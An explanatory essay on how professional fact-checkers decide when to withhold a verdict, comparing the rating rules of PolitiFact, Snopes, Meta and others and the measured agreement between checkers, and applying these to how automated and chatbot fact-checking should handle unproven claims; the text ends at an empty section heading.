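# What professional fact-checking implies for when AI should withhold a verdict

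## Claims, verdicts and ways of withholding one

Fact-checking means finding out whether a factual claim is true and publishing the answer with the evidence. Journalists do much of it, alongside researchers and civil society groups, and they mostly check politicians' statements and posts that spread on social media. Many checks end in a plain "true" or "false". Others cannot, because nobody has the records, credible sources disagree, or the claim could mean two things. AI developers now face the same difficulty, since chatbots receive such claims from millions of users and have to reply.

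### Checking before publication and after it

*Fact-Checking as Idea and Practice in Journalism* (Graves and Amazeen, 2019) traces the term "fact-checking" to American magazines. *Time* and *The New Yorker* set up the first dedicated departments in the 1920s, and their staff confirmed the details of each article before it went to press. In-house checkers at some publishers still work this way. According to *Human and technological infrastructures of fact-checking* (2022), they verify every line of a story, partly to protect the publisher from lawsuits, and fix or remove errors without drawing attention to them.

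External fact-checking starts from a statement that is already public. Snopes, a site that examines online rumours, began in 1995. FactCheck.org followed in 2003, PolitiFact and *The Washington Post*'s Fact Checker in 2007, and the practice then spread from the United States to the rest of the world. A magazine checker who cannot confirm a sentence can cut it before anyone reads it, but when an external checker cannot confirm a claim, it keeps circulating whether or not she publishes anything.

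Ryan (2026), in *2026 census*, counted 437 active fact-checking projects in 116 countries and 70 languages on June 1, 2026. The count was for the Duke Reporters' Lab, a centre at Duke University that has tracked the field since 2014. The total is down from a peak of 464 in 2024 but still more than twice what it was at the end of 2016. Ten projects opened in 2025 and more than 30 stopped, and the *Post* gave up its Fact Checker column after almost 20 years.

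Most fact-checking organisations are small. Of the 141 surveyed for the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), 61.7% had ten or fewer full-time employees. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) notes that a single check can take a professional several hours or days. Teams of that size can check only a fraction of what people say in public, which is the main argument for automating some of the work.

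### From a claim to a published verdict

*Show Me the Work* (Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein, 2025) describes four steps that fact-checkers around the world broadly share: choosing a claim, searching for evidence, deciding on a verdict, and writing it up.

Fact-checkers choose which claims to check by a kind of triage. Procter, Arana-Catania and colleagues (2023), in *Some Observations on Fact-Checking Work with Implications for Computational Support*, interviewed staff at Full Fact, an independent British organisation, and at a large British news organisation. One news editor had three tests: how far the claim has spread, how much harm it could do, and whether a published check would only give it more publicity. A claim that fails these tests may still be monitored. An article on ivermectin, a drug that anti-vaccine groups promoted during the COVID-19 pandemic, was held back for months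 until people started rushing to buy the drug.

Fact-checkers often begin by asking the speaker for evidence. According to FactCheck.org's page *Our Process*, its staff read transcripts of talk shows, speeches and hearings, and when they suspect a statement is wrong, they ask whoever made it for support. If the support is missing or doesn't hold up, they do their own research. Fact-checkers prefer primary sources, such as official statistics and court documents, to news reports about them. They differ in how they use experts. Full Fact relies mainly on documents and consults specialists where the topic needs it, while the news organisation studied by Procter and colleagues goes to experts by default, to protect its reputation for impartiality.

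Guo and colleagues reproduce a PolitiFact example that illustrates the work involved in checking a claim. In a 2020 debate, Donald Trump said that he had brought back 700,000 manufacturing jobs and that Barack Obama and Joe Biden had brought back nothing. The checker needed job figures for both administrations and had to decide where each count should begin. The gain was about 450,000 jobs under Trump before the pandemic, and 916,000 under Obama and Biden from the start of the recovery after the Great Recession. PolitiFact rated the statement false.

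Fact-checkers usually decide the verdict with colleagues. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) describes the process at RMIT ABC Fact Check in Australia, where a researcher drafts the check, an experienced fact-checker looks for gaps, and the whole team then discusses the verdict. Most organisations express the result on a rating scale, though some reject scales as simplistic. Full Fact and the Italian site Pagella Politica write a sentence or more instead. This is still a verdict, because a fact-checker who writes "this claim contradicts the latest official figures" is as committed to a conclusion as one who writes "false".

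### Four reasons for withholding a verdict

Fact-checkers cannot verify some statements, or cannot verify them yet. "Cubist art is beautiful", an example from Guo and colleagues, is an opinion. "Our team will win on Saturday" is a prediction, which no evidence can settle before the match. PolitiFact's rule is "We don't check opinions". Applying it takes some judgement, because opinions and predictions often come with a factual premise. If the speaker adds that the team has not lost at home all year, a fact-checker can check that claim without ruling on the prediction.

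Insufficient evidence is a separate reason to withhold a verdict. "I woke up at 7 am today" is either true or false, but usually only the speaker can say which. Guo and colleagues class this sentence as uncheckable, along with the remark about cubism. The two are better kept apart when deciding what to tell a reader, because a phone log or a witness could later settle the waking time, but no such evidence could settle whether cubism is beautiful.

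Evidence can also be plentiful but conflicting. Suppose two cars collide at a crossing. One bystander is certain that the light was red, and another with an equally good view is certain that it was green. A third bystander won't help much, but camera footage might. A claim that relies on one witness and omits the other also belongs in this category, because the speaker has selected the evidence that suits them.

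Other claims are true or false depending on wording, place or date. "The legal drinking age is 18" is true in the United Kingdom and false in the United States. Thorne, Glockner and colleagues (2021) give this example in *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs*. They made nearly 11,000 claims from yes-or-no questions that people had typed into a search engine, and annotators compared the claims with Wikipedia articles. For 15% of the claims, some sections of the article supported the claim and others refuted it. Thorne and colleagues attribute these conflicts to context, because the answer differed by place or time. So a fair amount of apparently conflicting evidence may come from claims that leave out a detail. The share is probably different for disputed news events, where sources contradict each other more than the sections of an encyclopedia article do.

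Missing dates cause the same trouble. The annotator instructions for *AVeriTeC* (2023), a dataset of real claims for testing fact-checking software, include the sentence "Israel already had 50% of its population vaccinated", which nobody can check without knowing when the speaker said it. Ambiguous wording is harder to resolve, because the missing detail is what the speaker meant. One fact-checker told Procter and colleagues about an author who had written that vaccines "can't stop" the coronavirus spreading. She was right if she meant that some vaccinated people still catch it and pass it on, but wrong if she meant that vaccination makes no difference to the spread. The checker decided from the rest of the article that she meant the latter.

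Context does not always make an ambiguous claim clear. In the medical study *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), expert annotators reached different verdicts on patients' social media claims because they interpreted the claims differently. One patient, for example, reported an improvement without saying whether it was immediate or gradual. The experts still struggled to agree after the researchers added descriptions meant to narrow down each claim.

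*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) proposes that missing context is a problem only if adding it would change the verdict from true to false or the reverse. The drinking-age claim fails this test, while a claim that holds in every country doesn't need to name one. When a claim fails, a checker can still give separate verdicts, such as "true in the United Kingdom, false in the United States", which are more useful than an abstention.

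### Four ways of withholding one

The easiest option for a fact-checker who decides against a true or false verdict is not to publish. Three of the ten fact-checkers whom Warren and colleagues interviewed had abandoned claims for lack of information. But fact-checkers also drop claims for other reasons. FactCheck.org, whose mission is to reduce deception, drops a statement once the supporting material shows that it is accurate. Full Fact's editors pass over claims that few people have seen. Readers therefore can't learn anything about a claim from the lack of an article, because the claim could be true, trivial, unsettled or unnoticed.

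Fact-checkers can also publish their findings without a label. A Nigerian journalist in the same interviews said that when his organisation cannot verify a claim, it sets out all the facts and lets readers make up their minds. An article without a label withholds a verdict only if it also draws no conclusion. FactCheck.org, as *In Crowd Veritas* notes, never rates claims on a truth scale, yet its articles regularly conclude that a politician is wrong.

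Organisations can also explicitly label a claim "unproven" or "unverifiable", using the wording their own rules prescribe. Readers then know that someone investigated the claim and what they failed to find. A Polish fact-checker defended the practice to Warren and colleagues, saying that "the lack of information is also information" because it can show that a popular belief has no good data behind it.

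Fact-checkers choose which claims to examine, so they seldom have to refuse publicly to assess one. A chatbot, however, has to respond to whatever the user types, and its developer may have trained it to decline certain subjects. A reply such as "I can't discuss elections" withholds the evidence as well as the verdict, so the user cannot tell whether the evidence was weak or the subject was off limits.

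Any of the four reasons can lead to any of these courses. When the same record is missing, one organisation will drop the claim and another will publish it as unproven. An AI system can correctly recognise weak evidence and still handle it badly if it then only refuses.

### Why "half true" is a verdict

A middle rating is still a verdict, though it can look like a way of not deciding. WRAL's *How we determine Truth-O-Meter ratings* (2019), a broadcaster's copy of the definitions for PolitiFact's six-step scale, explains "half true" as partially accurate but lacking important details or taken out of context. Rating a claim "half true" takes at least as much evidence as rating it "false", because the checker has to know which part is accurate and what the speaker left out.

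A case from Procter and colleagues shows that a checker can know enough to judge a claim that is neither simply right nor simply wrong. Two people on a British television programme said that 90% of hospital patients with COVID-19 were unvaccinated, and urged viewers to get the vaccine. The real figure at the time was about 36%, according to the fact-checker who handled the claim, but vaccination did greatly reduce the chance of going to hospital. A verdict of "unproven" would have been a mistake, because the checker already knew that the number was wrong and that the advice was sound.

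This confusion occurs in research on automated systems. Warren and colleagues note that some studies simplify the task by merging fact-checkers' labels, combining "mixed evidence" with "unproven". The merged class includes both claims with plenty of evidence and claims with hardly any, and a model trained on such data cannot learn to tell them apart.

### The automated version

Fact-checkers already use AI, mostly as an assistant. In the survey by the International Fact-Checking Network, 53.3% of organisations had built AI tools into their work and 5.1% used none. Research was the most common use. 5.8% of organisations expected AI to take the lead within three years.

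Automated fact-checking in the full sense means that software produces the verdict, with little or no human review. Guo and colleagues divide the process into three steps, which follow the human ones fairly closely:

1. Find the claim. The software picks out statements worth checking from a speech or a stream of posts. With a chatbot, the user does this by asking.
2. Retrieve evidence. A search component pulls the most relevant documents from a collection or from the web.
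3. Judge. A model compares the claim with those documents, chooses a label, and ideally gives its grounds.

Researchers have since added to the list. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026), which sets shared tasks for developers of such systems, also includes searching for earlier fact-checks of the same claim, and its tasks now include writing complete fact-checking articles. In the organisers' evaluations, articles written by language models were considerably worse than those written by experts, especially at building a coherent argument from the evidence.

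In the standard set-up, which *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) still uses, the judging model chooses between "supports", "refutes" and "not enough information". Each label describes the relation between the claim and the documents that the search returned. For the earlier claim about the drinking age, the right label is "supports" if the search returns a page on British law, "refutes" if it returns a page on American law, and "not enough information" if it returns a history of brewing, even though the answer is easy to find online. For this reason, Guo and colleagues prefer "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false".

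"Not enough information" is the automated counterpart of "unproven", but it carries less weight. A fact-checker who publishes "unproven" has normally looked in several places and perhaps called an expert, while the software may only have searched badly. The three labels also include no separate option for conflicting evidence, or for a claim that can't be judged without a country or a date.

### Counting abstentions

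Abstention means declining to give a true or false verdict, whether by silence, refusal or an explicit "unproven". Coverage is the share of claims on which a system gives such a verdict. Selective accuracy is the share of those verdicts that are right.

Suppose that a tester has ten claims and knows whether each is true or false. A system gives a verdict on six of them, gets five right, and abstains on the other four. Its coverage is 6 out of 10, or 60%, and its selective accuracy is 5 out of 6, or about 83%. The developer could also set the same system to answer everything, or to answer only when it is nearly certain:

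| Setting | Verdicts given | Verdicts right | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict on every claim | 10 | 7 | 100% | 70% |
| Abstains on four claims | 6 | 5 | 60% | 83% |
| Verdict only when nearly certain | 2 | 2 | 20% | 100% |

The bottom row has perfect selective accuracy, but its coverage is so low that it is of little use to anyone with a question. Selective accuracy therefore means little unless coverage is reported with it. Which row is best depends on how much harm a wrong verdict does compared with a missing one.

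How labels are classified affects both coverage and selective accuracy. "Half true" is a verdict, so a tester who counts it as an abstention will understate coverage. Many benchmarks treat "not enough information" as another answer that can be right or wrong, so the accuracy they report is not selective accuracy.

Some real claims have no settled answer, a complication the example left out. Suppose this were true of three of the four claims on which the system abstained, and that a public record would have settled the fourth. Three abstentions would then be correct, and the fourth would have happened because the system failed to look for the record. Coverage would still be 60% and selective accuracy 83%, so a tester has to examine the withheld claims one by one to tell sound caution from a poor search.

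## What fact-checkers' published rules say about unproven claims

A tester needs a standard for deciding whether an abstention was right, and many fact-checkers publish one in their rules for choosing a rating. The rules differ most on claims that nobody can prove or disprove. PolitiFact expects the speaker to prove such a claim, Snopes labels it "Unproven", and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, gives its partner fact-checkers no rating for it.

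### PolitiFact puts the burden on the speaker

PolitiFact has six ratings, none of which means "unproven": True, Mostly True, Half True, Mostly False, False and Pants on Fire. The lowest is for an inaccurate statement that also "makes a ridiculous claim". Adair (2013) listed the same ratings in *Principles of PolitiFact*, and PolitiFact's *Corrections and Updates* page still has them in 2026.

Adair wrote that PolitiFact will try to verify what people say, but that "the burden of proof is on the person making the statement". In a later version of the rules, *The Principles of the Truth-O-Meter*, PolitiFact's editors kept this rule and also wrote that they rate a statement on the information known when the speaker made it.

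The timing rule protects a speaker who relied on official figures that an agency later revised, but it also counts against a speaker whose unsupported claim later proves true. Suppose someone accuses a minister of corruption in March without evidence, and a court convicts the minister in June. Read literally, the rule leaves the accuser's bad rating in place, because the conviction was not known in March. PolitiFact has not always been that literal, and in 2021 it withdrew a rating on the origin of COVID-19.

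At PolitiFact, a reporter proposes a rating and agrees on it with an editor. Two more editors then join them to discuss whether the statement is literally true, whether it has another reading, whether the speaker proved it, and how PolitiFact has treated similar statements before. It takes two of the three editors' votes to decide the rating. Louis Jacobson, PolitiFact's chief correspondent, told the Greek journalism organisation iMEdD in May 2026 that the editors can still vote but usually agree without doing so.

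Neither version of the rules specifies which of the six ratings an unsupported claim should get. PolitiFact defines "False" as "not accurate", which describes the claim and not the speaker's evidence for it, so the editors have to decide for themselves how to rate a claim that lacks evidence. In a much-discussed case in 2012, Harry Reid, who led the Democrats in the US Senate, said someone had told him that Mitt Romney, the Republican candidate for president, had paid no taxes for ten years. PolitiFact rated the claim Pants on Fire, although Nieman Lab, which covers journalism, pointed out that nobody could know whether Romney had paid taxes until someone produced evidence.

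### Snopes, 211 Check and VERA Files have a label for it

Snopes' *Unproven* defines the rating as one for claims that staff cannot judge true or false after examining the available evidence, because that evidence is "inconclusive or self-contradictory". An older wording, which survives in Propaganda Critic's *Debunking Rumors With Snopes*, covered only claims with too little evidence to establish them as true and no definitive proof that they were false. The newer definition is broader and puts insufficient evidence and conflicting evidence under one label, so a reader has to open the article to find out which of the two Snopes found.

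The claims Snopes has rated "Unproven" vary widely. Some are old quotations that nobody can trace, such as one attributed to Mark Twain about fooling people. One is a legal question, whether Barack Obama could serve as vice president, on which the US Constitution is ambiguous. A claim from May 2023, that the series *Breaking Bad* would leave Netflix in February 2025, could be settled by waiting. Snopes also gave the rating to the claim that sinking ice means someone has spiked a drink, although experts called it far-fetched. Readers therefore can't tell from the label how likely a claim is, or whether it will ever be settled.

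On its ratings page, 211 Check, a fact-checking project in South Sudan, similarly defines "Unproven" as a statement that publicly available evidence "neither proves nor disproves", and adds that more research is needed. The fact-checker and two editors discuss each rating and vote if they do not all agree. Readers see the same label after a two-to-one vote as after a unanimous decision, though the split could be useful information when the evidence is weak.

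VERA Files (2020), a Philippine organisation, calls its category "Unproven/No basis" and reserves it for claims that no existing evidence can prove or disprove. Taken literally, this is a harder test to meet than 211 Check's, because a checker can establish that she found nothing in public sources but can hardly establish that no evidence exists in private records. The label also combines a description of the evidence ("unproven") with a criticism of whoever made the claim ("no basis"), and the two suit different claims.

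Rating systems often group unproven claims with unfounded ones. *A Simplified Fact-checking Rating System* describes how the Social Media Lab, which tracked misinformation during the pandemic, sorted the ratings that fact-checkers had given to 6,593 claims about COVID-19 in 2020. The lab's researchers put the labels into four groups and found 99 wordings for "false" and 16 for "unproven", including "unsupported" and "unfounded". Merging the labels made their dashboard simpler, but a claim can be unproven without being unfounded. For example, an accusation backed by one credible witness has some foundation even though it hasn't been proven.

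### Meta's partners can choose "missing context" but not "unproven"

In a programme run by Meta, independent fact-checkers rate posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta's *How fact-checking works*, last updated in April 2025, lists six ratings: False, Altered, Partly False, Missing Context, Satire and True. Meta shows posts rated False or Altered to far fewer people and reduces the reach of Partly False posts by less. For posts rated Missing Context, it mostly adds information from the fact-checkers. Accounts that repeatedly share False or Altered content can lose the ability to advertise and earn money.

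These penalties may explain why the list has no "unproven" label. A label that reduces a user's audience needs firmer support than one that only informs readers, and Meta's *Content that fact-checkers prioritise* stresses "provably false claims". TechRadar reported nine earlier options, including "mixture", "opinion" and "not eligible", none of which meant "unproven" either. Facebook introduced "altered" and "missing context" in August 2020, according to Poynter (2020).

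Meta's *Content ratings fact-checkers use* defines "missing context" as content that "implies a false claim without directly stating it". An example is a clip of a crowd chanting that its protest is peaceful, cut from a longer video in which the same people start a fight. A checker has to know that the implied claim is false to use this rating, so she cannot use it for a post whose truth nobody knows.

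An unsupported accusation can still fall under "False", which covers content with "no basis in fact". Meta's examples include a claim, made without evidence, that government insiders carried out a terror attack to provide a pretext for war, but Meta lists this under conspiracy theories that reach an implausible conclusion. A plausible accusation that lacks evidence is harder to place. Meta does recognise this category in *Fact-Checked Misinformation*, under which it removes some "unverifiable rumors" that break its Community Standards.

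The missing rating causes difficulty for partners with broader scales. In 2020 VERA Files used a rating system that included "Unproven/No basis" and also covered its Facebook work, but Facebook had no matching option. A checker in that position has to choose a harsher rating or leave the post unrated.

Meta has ended the programme in the United States but was still running it elsewhere in September 2026. Its replacement is Community Notes, in which users write notes on posts and a note appears only if contributors who normally disagree find it helpful. The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reports that on September 9 Meta announced a test of the notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. Meta aims to replace professional fact-checking there but gave no date. The Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its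 moderation decisions, urged the company to keep fact-checkers, partly because the notes often rely on their work.

### Writing a sentence instead

Full Fact's practice of writing a conclusion instead of giving a rating fits the mission that Mevan Babakar, then its head of automated fact-checking, described in Facebook's *Automation Plus Expert Journalism* (2019). She said the organisation wanted to give readers "the power to decide what and who to believe" by tracing information to its primary sources. Full Fact's work for Facebook led her colleague Tom Phillips to question the use of labels. In *Facebook's content verification efforts still insufficient to fight false news*, he asked when it becomes misleading to label a roughly correct claim "true". The label "mixture" was often a poor fit too. For example, some viral posts misled people by listing real side effects of vaccines without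 saying how rare they were, although nothing in the lists was false.

Snopes shares some of this worry and concedes on its *Fact Check Ratings* page that a one-word assessment can mislead. But it responds by offering a wider choice of labels, each attached to the exact wording of a claim.

For an unproven claim, a sentence has a clear advantage over a rating because it can tell the reader what is missing and who could supply it. For example, a checker can write "the ministry has not published its contracts for 2024, and the company did not reply". But sentences are hard to count, compare or process with software. Facebook needed a rating before it could act on a post, so Full Fact began supplying ratings in 2019, as its *How we suggest people on Facebook and Instagram correct posts* (2021) explains. The options included "false" and "partly false".

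A fair number of organisations may not use labels. The Social Media Lab found a rating system at 113 of the 223 organisations that had checked claims about COVID-19. For the other 110, it found either no rating system in use or no public description of one, so some may have had unpublished rules.

### "No evidence" during the pandemic

The rules became harder to apply during COVID-19, because people wanted answers before scientists and statisticians had them. In July 2020 Cristina Tardáguila, then associate director of the International Fact-Checking Network, reviewed more than 7,800 checks by 99 organisations for Poynter (2020). She found at least 107 that concluded there was "no evidence" instead of calling the claim false. That is about 1.4% of the total, but a third of the 107 had appeared in the previous two months.

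Tardáguila argues for these verdicts on the grounds that a "false" rating is less credible without public data that lets readers follow the reasoning, however obviously wrong the claim may look. She praised how FactCheckNI, in Northern Ireland, handled posts claiming that suicides had risen by 200% during lockdown. The checkers could neither confirm nor deny the figure, so they wrote that no public data supported it. She added that when a claim is in doubt, fact-checkers should warn people and ask them not to share it.

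This is a good argument for being honest about missing data, but her examples differ more than their shared wording suggests. Death statistics could later settle the claim about suicides. Another check, by Science Feedback, dealt with a rumour that American hospital laboratories were faking positive tests. It called the rumour "unsupported", but also explained that false positives were rare, which is a reason to disbelieve it. A Bolivian organisation used "no evidence" for the hope that llama antibodies might help against the virus, while scientists in Belgium were still studying them. A reader who sees only "no evidence" cannot tell whether experts have good reason to reject a claim or are still researching it.

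Tardáguila also described the labels as a way of alerting people to "highly dubious content". That makes "no evidence" a milder form of "false" rather than a neutral report that evidence is missing. This may be the right message for the claim about faked tests, but it is less fair to the claim about llamas.

### One accusation under six sets of rules

Suppose that a post accuses a transport minister of taking a bribe from a road builder. The minister denies it. The person who wrote the post offers no evidence, and fact-checkers find no payment, court file or witness, but they also find nothing that rules the bribe out. The published rules point to these results:

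| Rules | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | False, or Pants on Fire if the editors find the claim ridiculous | The accuser has not proved it |
| Snopes | Unproven | The evidence is inconclusive |
| 211 Check | Unproven | Public evidence points neither way |
| VERA Files | Unproven/No basis | No known evidence proves or disproves it |
| Meta | No rating, or False if the checker sees an implausible conspiracy theory | Nobody can show that it is false |
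| Full Fact, on its own site | A sentence, such as "we found no evidence for this" | It can describe the gap without a label |

Voice of San Diego's *Fact Check* page has yet another option, "Unfounded", for statements with insufficient evidence behind them.

The organisations agree about the facts of the case. They differ because some are judging whether the accuser was entitled to make the claim and others whether the minister took the money. The accuser clearly wasn't entitled to make it, because nobody should publish an accusation of bribery with nothing to support it. But the checkers don't know whether the minister took the bribe. PolitiFact's editors discuss both whether a statement is literally true and whether the speaker proved it, then have to express both answers on a single scale whose definitions are all about accuracy. A reader who sees "False" will probably conclude that the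 minister is innocent, which no one has established.

A failed search is sometimes strong evidence that a claim is false, as some real bribery claims show. In early 2025, posts claimed that Ukraine had released a list of American politicians who took kickbacks. Atienza (2025), in *No, Ukraine Didn't Release List Of Politicians Taking Bribes*, rated the claim false for the site Check Your Fact, citing "no evidence" after finding no news reports of such a list. PolitiFact searched two news databases, wrote to the Ukrainian president's office without getting a reply, and rated the claim Pants on Fire. The release of such a list would have been front-page news, so the lack of any report is a good reason to think it never happened, and neither verdict depends on a burden-of-proof rule. The same reasoning supports Majchrowicz (2021), *No evidence that Burisma admitted paying Joe Biden $900,000*,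 which rates its claim False even though the headline says "no evidence". The post was about a public admission in a Ukrainian court, which reporters could have been expected to notice.

Finding no evidence of a secret bribe is much weaker grounds for doubt, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a checker gives an accusation a 10% chance of being true before she looks into it. If it concerns a published list, which the press would report 99 times in 100, finding no report cuts the chance to about 0.1%. If it concerns a hidden payment that would leave a discoverable trace only 5 times in 100, finding no trace cuts the chance to only about 9.5%. Her search justifies rating the claim about the list "False", but she could give the claim about the payment that rating only by applying the burden-of-proof rule. The rule therefore matters most for claims where the search was least informative,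 such as Reid's claim about Romney's private tax affairs.

Published rules are also a poor guide to how fact-checkers handle unproven claims in practice. PolitiFact's editors can choose not to rate a claim at all. In 2023 Donald Trump said that evidence had revealed a $5 million bribe to Joe Biden from Ukraine. The allegation came from an informant and was recorded on a type of FBI form that contains unverified information. News outlets reported that law enforcement could not substantiate it. PolitiFact seems to have covered this in an ordinary story without a rating. Its rules don't explain why one bribery allegation should get a story and another a "False" rating, and the past decisions that its editors consult are not written up as a code. Rating pages also don't show how many claims an organisation dropped because it could not settle them, or whether two organisations with the same definition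 of "unproven" would apply it to the same claims.

### Whether the burden-of-proof rule suits an AI system

The main argument for the rule is that it stops people from benefiting from baseless accusations. Anyone can make up a claim that a minister took a bribe, and the minister may never be able to disprove it. If fact-checkers rate every such claim "unproven", the accuser has succeeded in casting doubt on the minister. An accusation without evidence is also uninformative, in the same way as the sentence "It is raining but I have no evidence that it is raining". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, that sentence is odd because the second half removes any reason to take the first half as information about the weather.

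But that argument supports ignoring the accusation, not believing the opposite. A listener who learns that the speaker has no idea about the weather should go back to whatever she thought before, not conclude that it is dry. The rule also favours people who control the records. An official who takes bribes has good reason to leave no trace, and a junior employee who reports him may be unable to name her sources safely. Rating her accusation "False" would be an error and would protect the official.

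Fact-checkers reduce these risks by contacting the speaker first, which PolitiFact always attempts and Snopes tries whenever possible. A chatbot usually replies within seconds without contacting anyone, so it can find that an accuser has published no evidence but can't tell whether the accuser has any. A developer who adopts the rule without this step is therefore adopting only part of it, even in cases involving a named politician.

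When a post is anonymous, there may be nobody to ask. PolitiFact still rates such material, as it did with the Facebook video about Ukrainian kickbacks. There is arguably more reason to be strict with anonymous accusers, since they don't risk their reputations. But a judgement about the speaker is of little use when nobody knows who the speaker is, and people who ask about the post mostly want to know whether the minister took the bribe.

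The rule doesn't work when the claim comes from a user's own question. Someone who asks "Did the minister take a bribe?" has asserted nothing and so has no burden of proof. Another user may ask whether it is true that the minister has never taken a bribe, and no record proves that either. A system that answered "false" to every unsupported claim would tell the first user that the minister didn't take a bribe and the second that the minister did. A fact-checker who picks one statement by one speaker rarely faces this problem, but a chatbot with millions of users will get the question in both forms.

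One fix is to put the burden of proof on the stranger claim, no matter who raised it. A logic textbook, LibreTexts' *Not Accepting the Burden of Proof*, recommends this and counts a claim as strange if most experts in the area would be likely to reject it. This works for a rumour that vaccines contain microchips, because experts know a lot about vaccines and the rumour conflicts with that knowledge. It works much less well for the accusation against the minister, because there are no experts on whether he took the payment, and the accusation might not be strange at all in a country where bribery is common. An AI system can reasonably use background knowledge to call a claim unlikely, but it should then give that knowledge as its reason, not the accuser's silence.

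The timing rule needs adjusting too. Truth-bot, a small automated checker, limits its searches to the period of the claim, so that it doesn't use a 2026 article to judge a claim from 2022. That is sensible for judging whether a politician spoke responsibly in 2022, but a user who asks about the minister today wants the latest evidence, including a conviction that came after the post.

A system also needs a category for claims it cannot settle. Lenz, a claim-checking site, gave "Mixed 5/10" to the claim that Volodymyr Zelensky had been nominated for the 2026 Nobel Peace Prize. A professor had said publicly that he had nominated Zelensky, and the Nobel committee keeps nominations secret. The claim therefore has one plausible witness and no confirmation. A score in the middle of the scale hides both facts and wrongly makes the claim look half right.

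In the minister's case, a chatbot could keep the useful part of the burden-of-proof rule by answering both questions in words. It could say that the accuser has published no evidence, so the post gives no reason to believe there was a bribe, and that the public record does not rule one out.

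## How often fact-checkers agree with one another

Published rules can't show whether two fact-checkers would rate the same claim alike. Researchers have tested this in two ways. Some compare verdicts on claims that two organisations both happened to check, and mostly report that the verdicts are consistent. Others pay several fact-checkers to rate the same material separately, and report only fair or moderate agreement. The gap matters because AI developers often treat fact-checkers' verdicts as the right answers when they score a model.

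### Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of claims that two checkers rate the same. This share can mislead when one rating is very common, as "false" is in fact-checking, because two people who each call 80% of claims false will often match by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose that checkers A and B each rate the same 100 claims:

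| | B says false | B says true | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A says false | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| A says true | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

If two fact-checkers rate the same 100 claims, each calls 80 of them false and 20 true, and they agree on 80 claims, their observed agreement is 0.80. If their ratings were independent, both would say "false" for 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the claims and "true" for 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Chance agreement is therefore 0.68, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. If each had called half the claims false, chance agreement would have been 0.50, and the same observed agreement would have given a kappa of 0.60.

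A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. By a common convention, which *Decide less, communicate more* repeats, 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha also correct for chance agreement and work for more than two raters. A correlation measures whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together, so if one checker is always one step harsher than another, their ratings correlate perfectly even though they never match.

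### PolitiFact and *The Washington Post*

*Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compared PolitiFact with the *Post*'s Fact Checker, which gave misleading statements between one and four "Pinocchios". Both had checked only about one statement in ten. They agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less often on statements in the middle of the scale, around "Half True" and "Mostly False". *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) cites agreement as low as 0.47 from Lim's published paper.

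A 2017 draft had attracted more attention. Its abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?*, gave a kappa of 0.52 and described this as "little agreement". Lim's published abstract said more mildly that fact-checkers "disagree more often than one might suppose", although the published figure of 0.47 indicates, if anything, less agreement.

The draft also reported that 14 of 70 shared statements had received "completely opposite" ratings, which led to headlines about fact-checkers who couldn't agree on the truth. Poynter (2017) found no statement that one organisation had rated true and the other false. Lim had divided each scale into a true half and a false half, so "Half True" counted as true and three Pinocchios as false, though the two ratings are adjacent. In earlier work on political advertisements, the communications scholar Michelle Amazeen had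 treated all degrees of inaccuracy as the same and found much higher consistency. She told Poynter that she did this because one Pinocchio did not reliably correspond to any PolitiFact rating.

Agreement also varies by topic. *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) summarises a 2015 study by Marietta, Barker and Bowser of how PolitiFact, the *Post* and FactCheck.org had handled three disputed subjects. The organisations agreed that climate change exists but disagreed about the consequences of the national debt, and only PolitiFact had checked claims about the influence of racism. Whether the debt is dangerous depends on forecasts and on what counts as danger, so disagreement about it is less surprising than disagreement about a temperature record would be.

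The largest comparison of the two organisations concerns Donald Trump's first term. In *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023) took 513 of his statements that PolitiFact had rated "Half True" or lower and found 77.4% of them in the *Post*'s database of 30,573 false or misleading claims. The 109 statements rated on both scales showed a moderate correlation of 0.45. The *Post* judged "Pants on Fire" statements in nearly the same way, but its Pinocchio ratings for "Half True" statements looked almost random. Most differences were a single step. One of the larger ones concerned Trump's claim to have won awards for environmental protection. The *Post* gave it four Pinocchios, the worst rating on its ordinary scale, but PolitiFact rated it "Half True" because he had once received an award for donating land.

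Markowitz and colleagues also conclude that the organisations agree almost completely on whether a statement is true or false. Of 64 Trump statements that PolitiFact had rated "True" or "Mostly True", only one appeared among those the *Post* had listed as false. Of 100 randomly sampled PolitiFact checks, Snopes had covered eight and FactCheck.org 21, and neither contradicted PolitiFact.

This conclusion is probably right for clear cases, but the study was unlikely to find many contradictions. The *Post*'s database contained no true statements. If PolitiFact called a statement false and the *Post* thought it true, the statement would be missing from the database, just like one the *Post* had never looked at. Of the 513 statements, 116 were missing. The lack of true statements probably also lowers the correlation, because ratings vary less when all of them are bad.

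A smaller exercise in the paper is more relevant to abstention. The four researchers each fact-checked the same ten statements without consulting published checks, and could answer "true", "false" or "uncertain". They were unanimous on eight. On the other two, three researchers answered "false", while the fourth also believed each statement was false but thought the evidence too ambiguous to justify the label. They therefore disagreed only over how much evidence a verdict needs.

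Nobody can extend these comparisons to new claims. Ryan notes that Glenn Kessler, who had long run the *Post*'s column, took a buyout in July 2025.

### Snopes and PolitiFact

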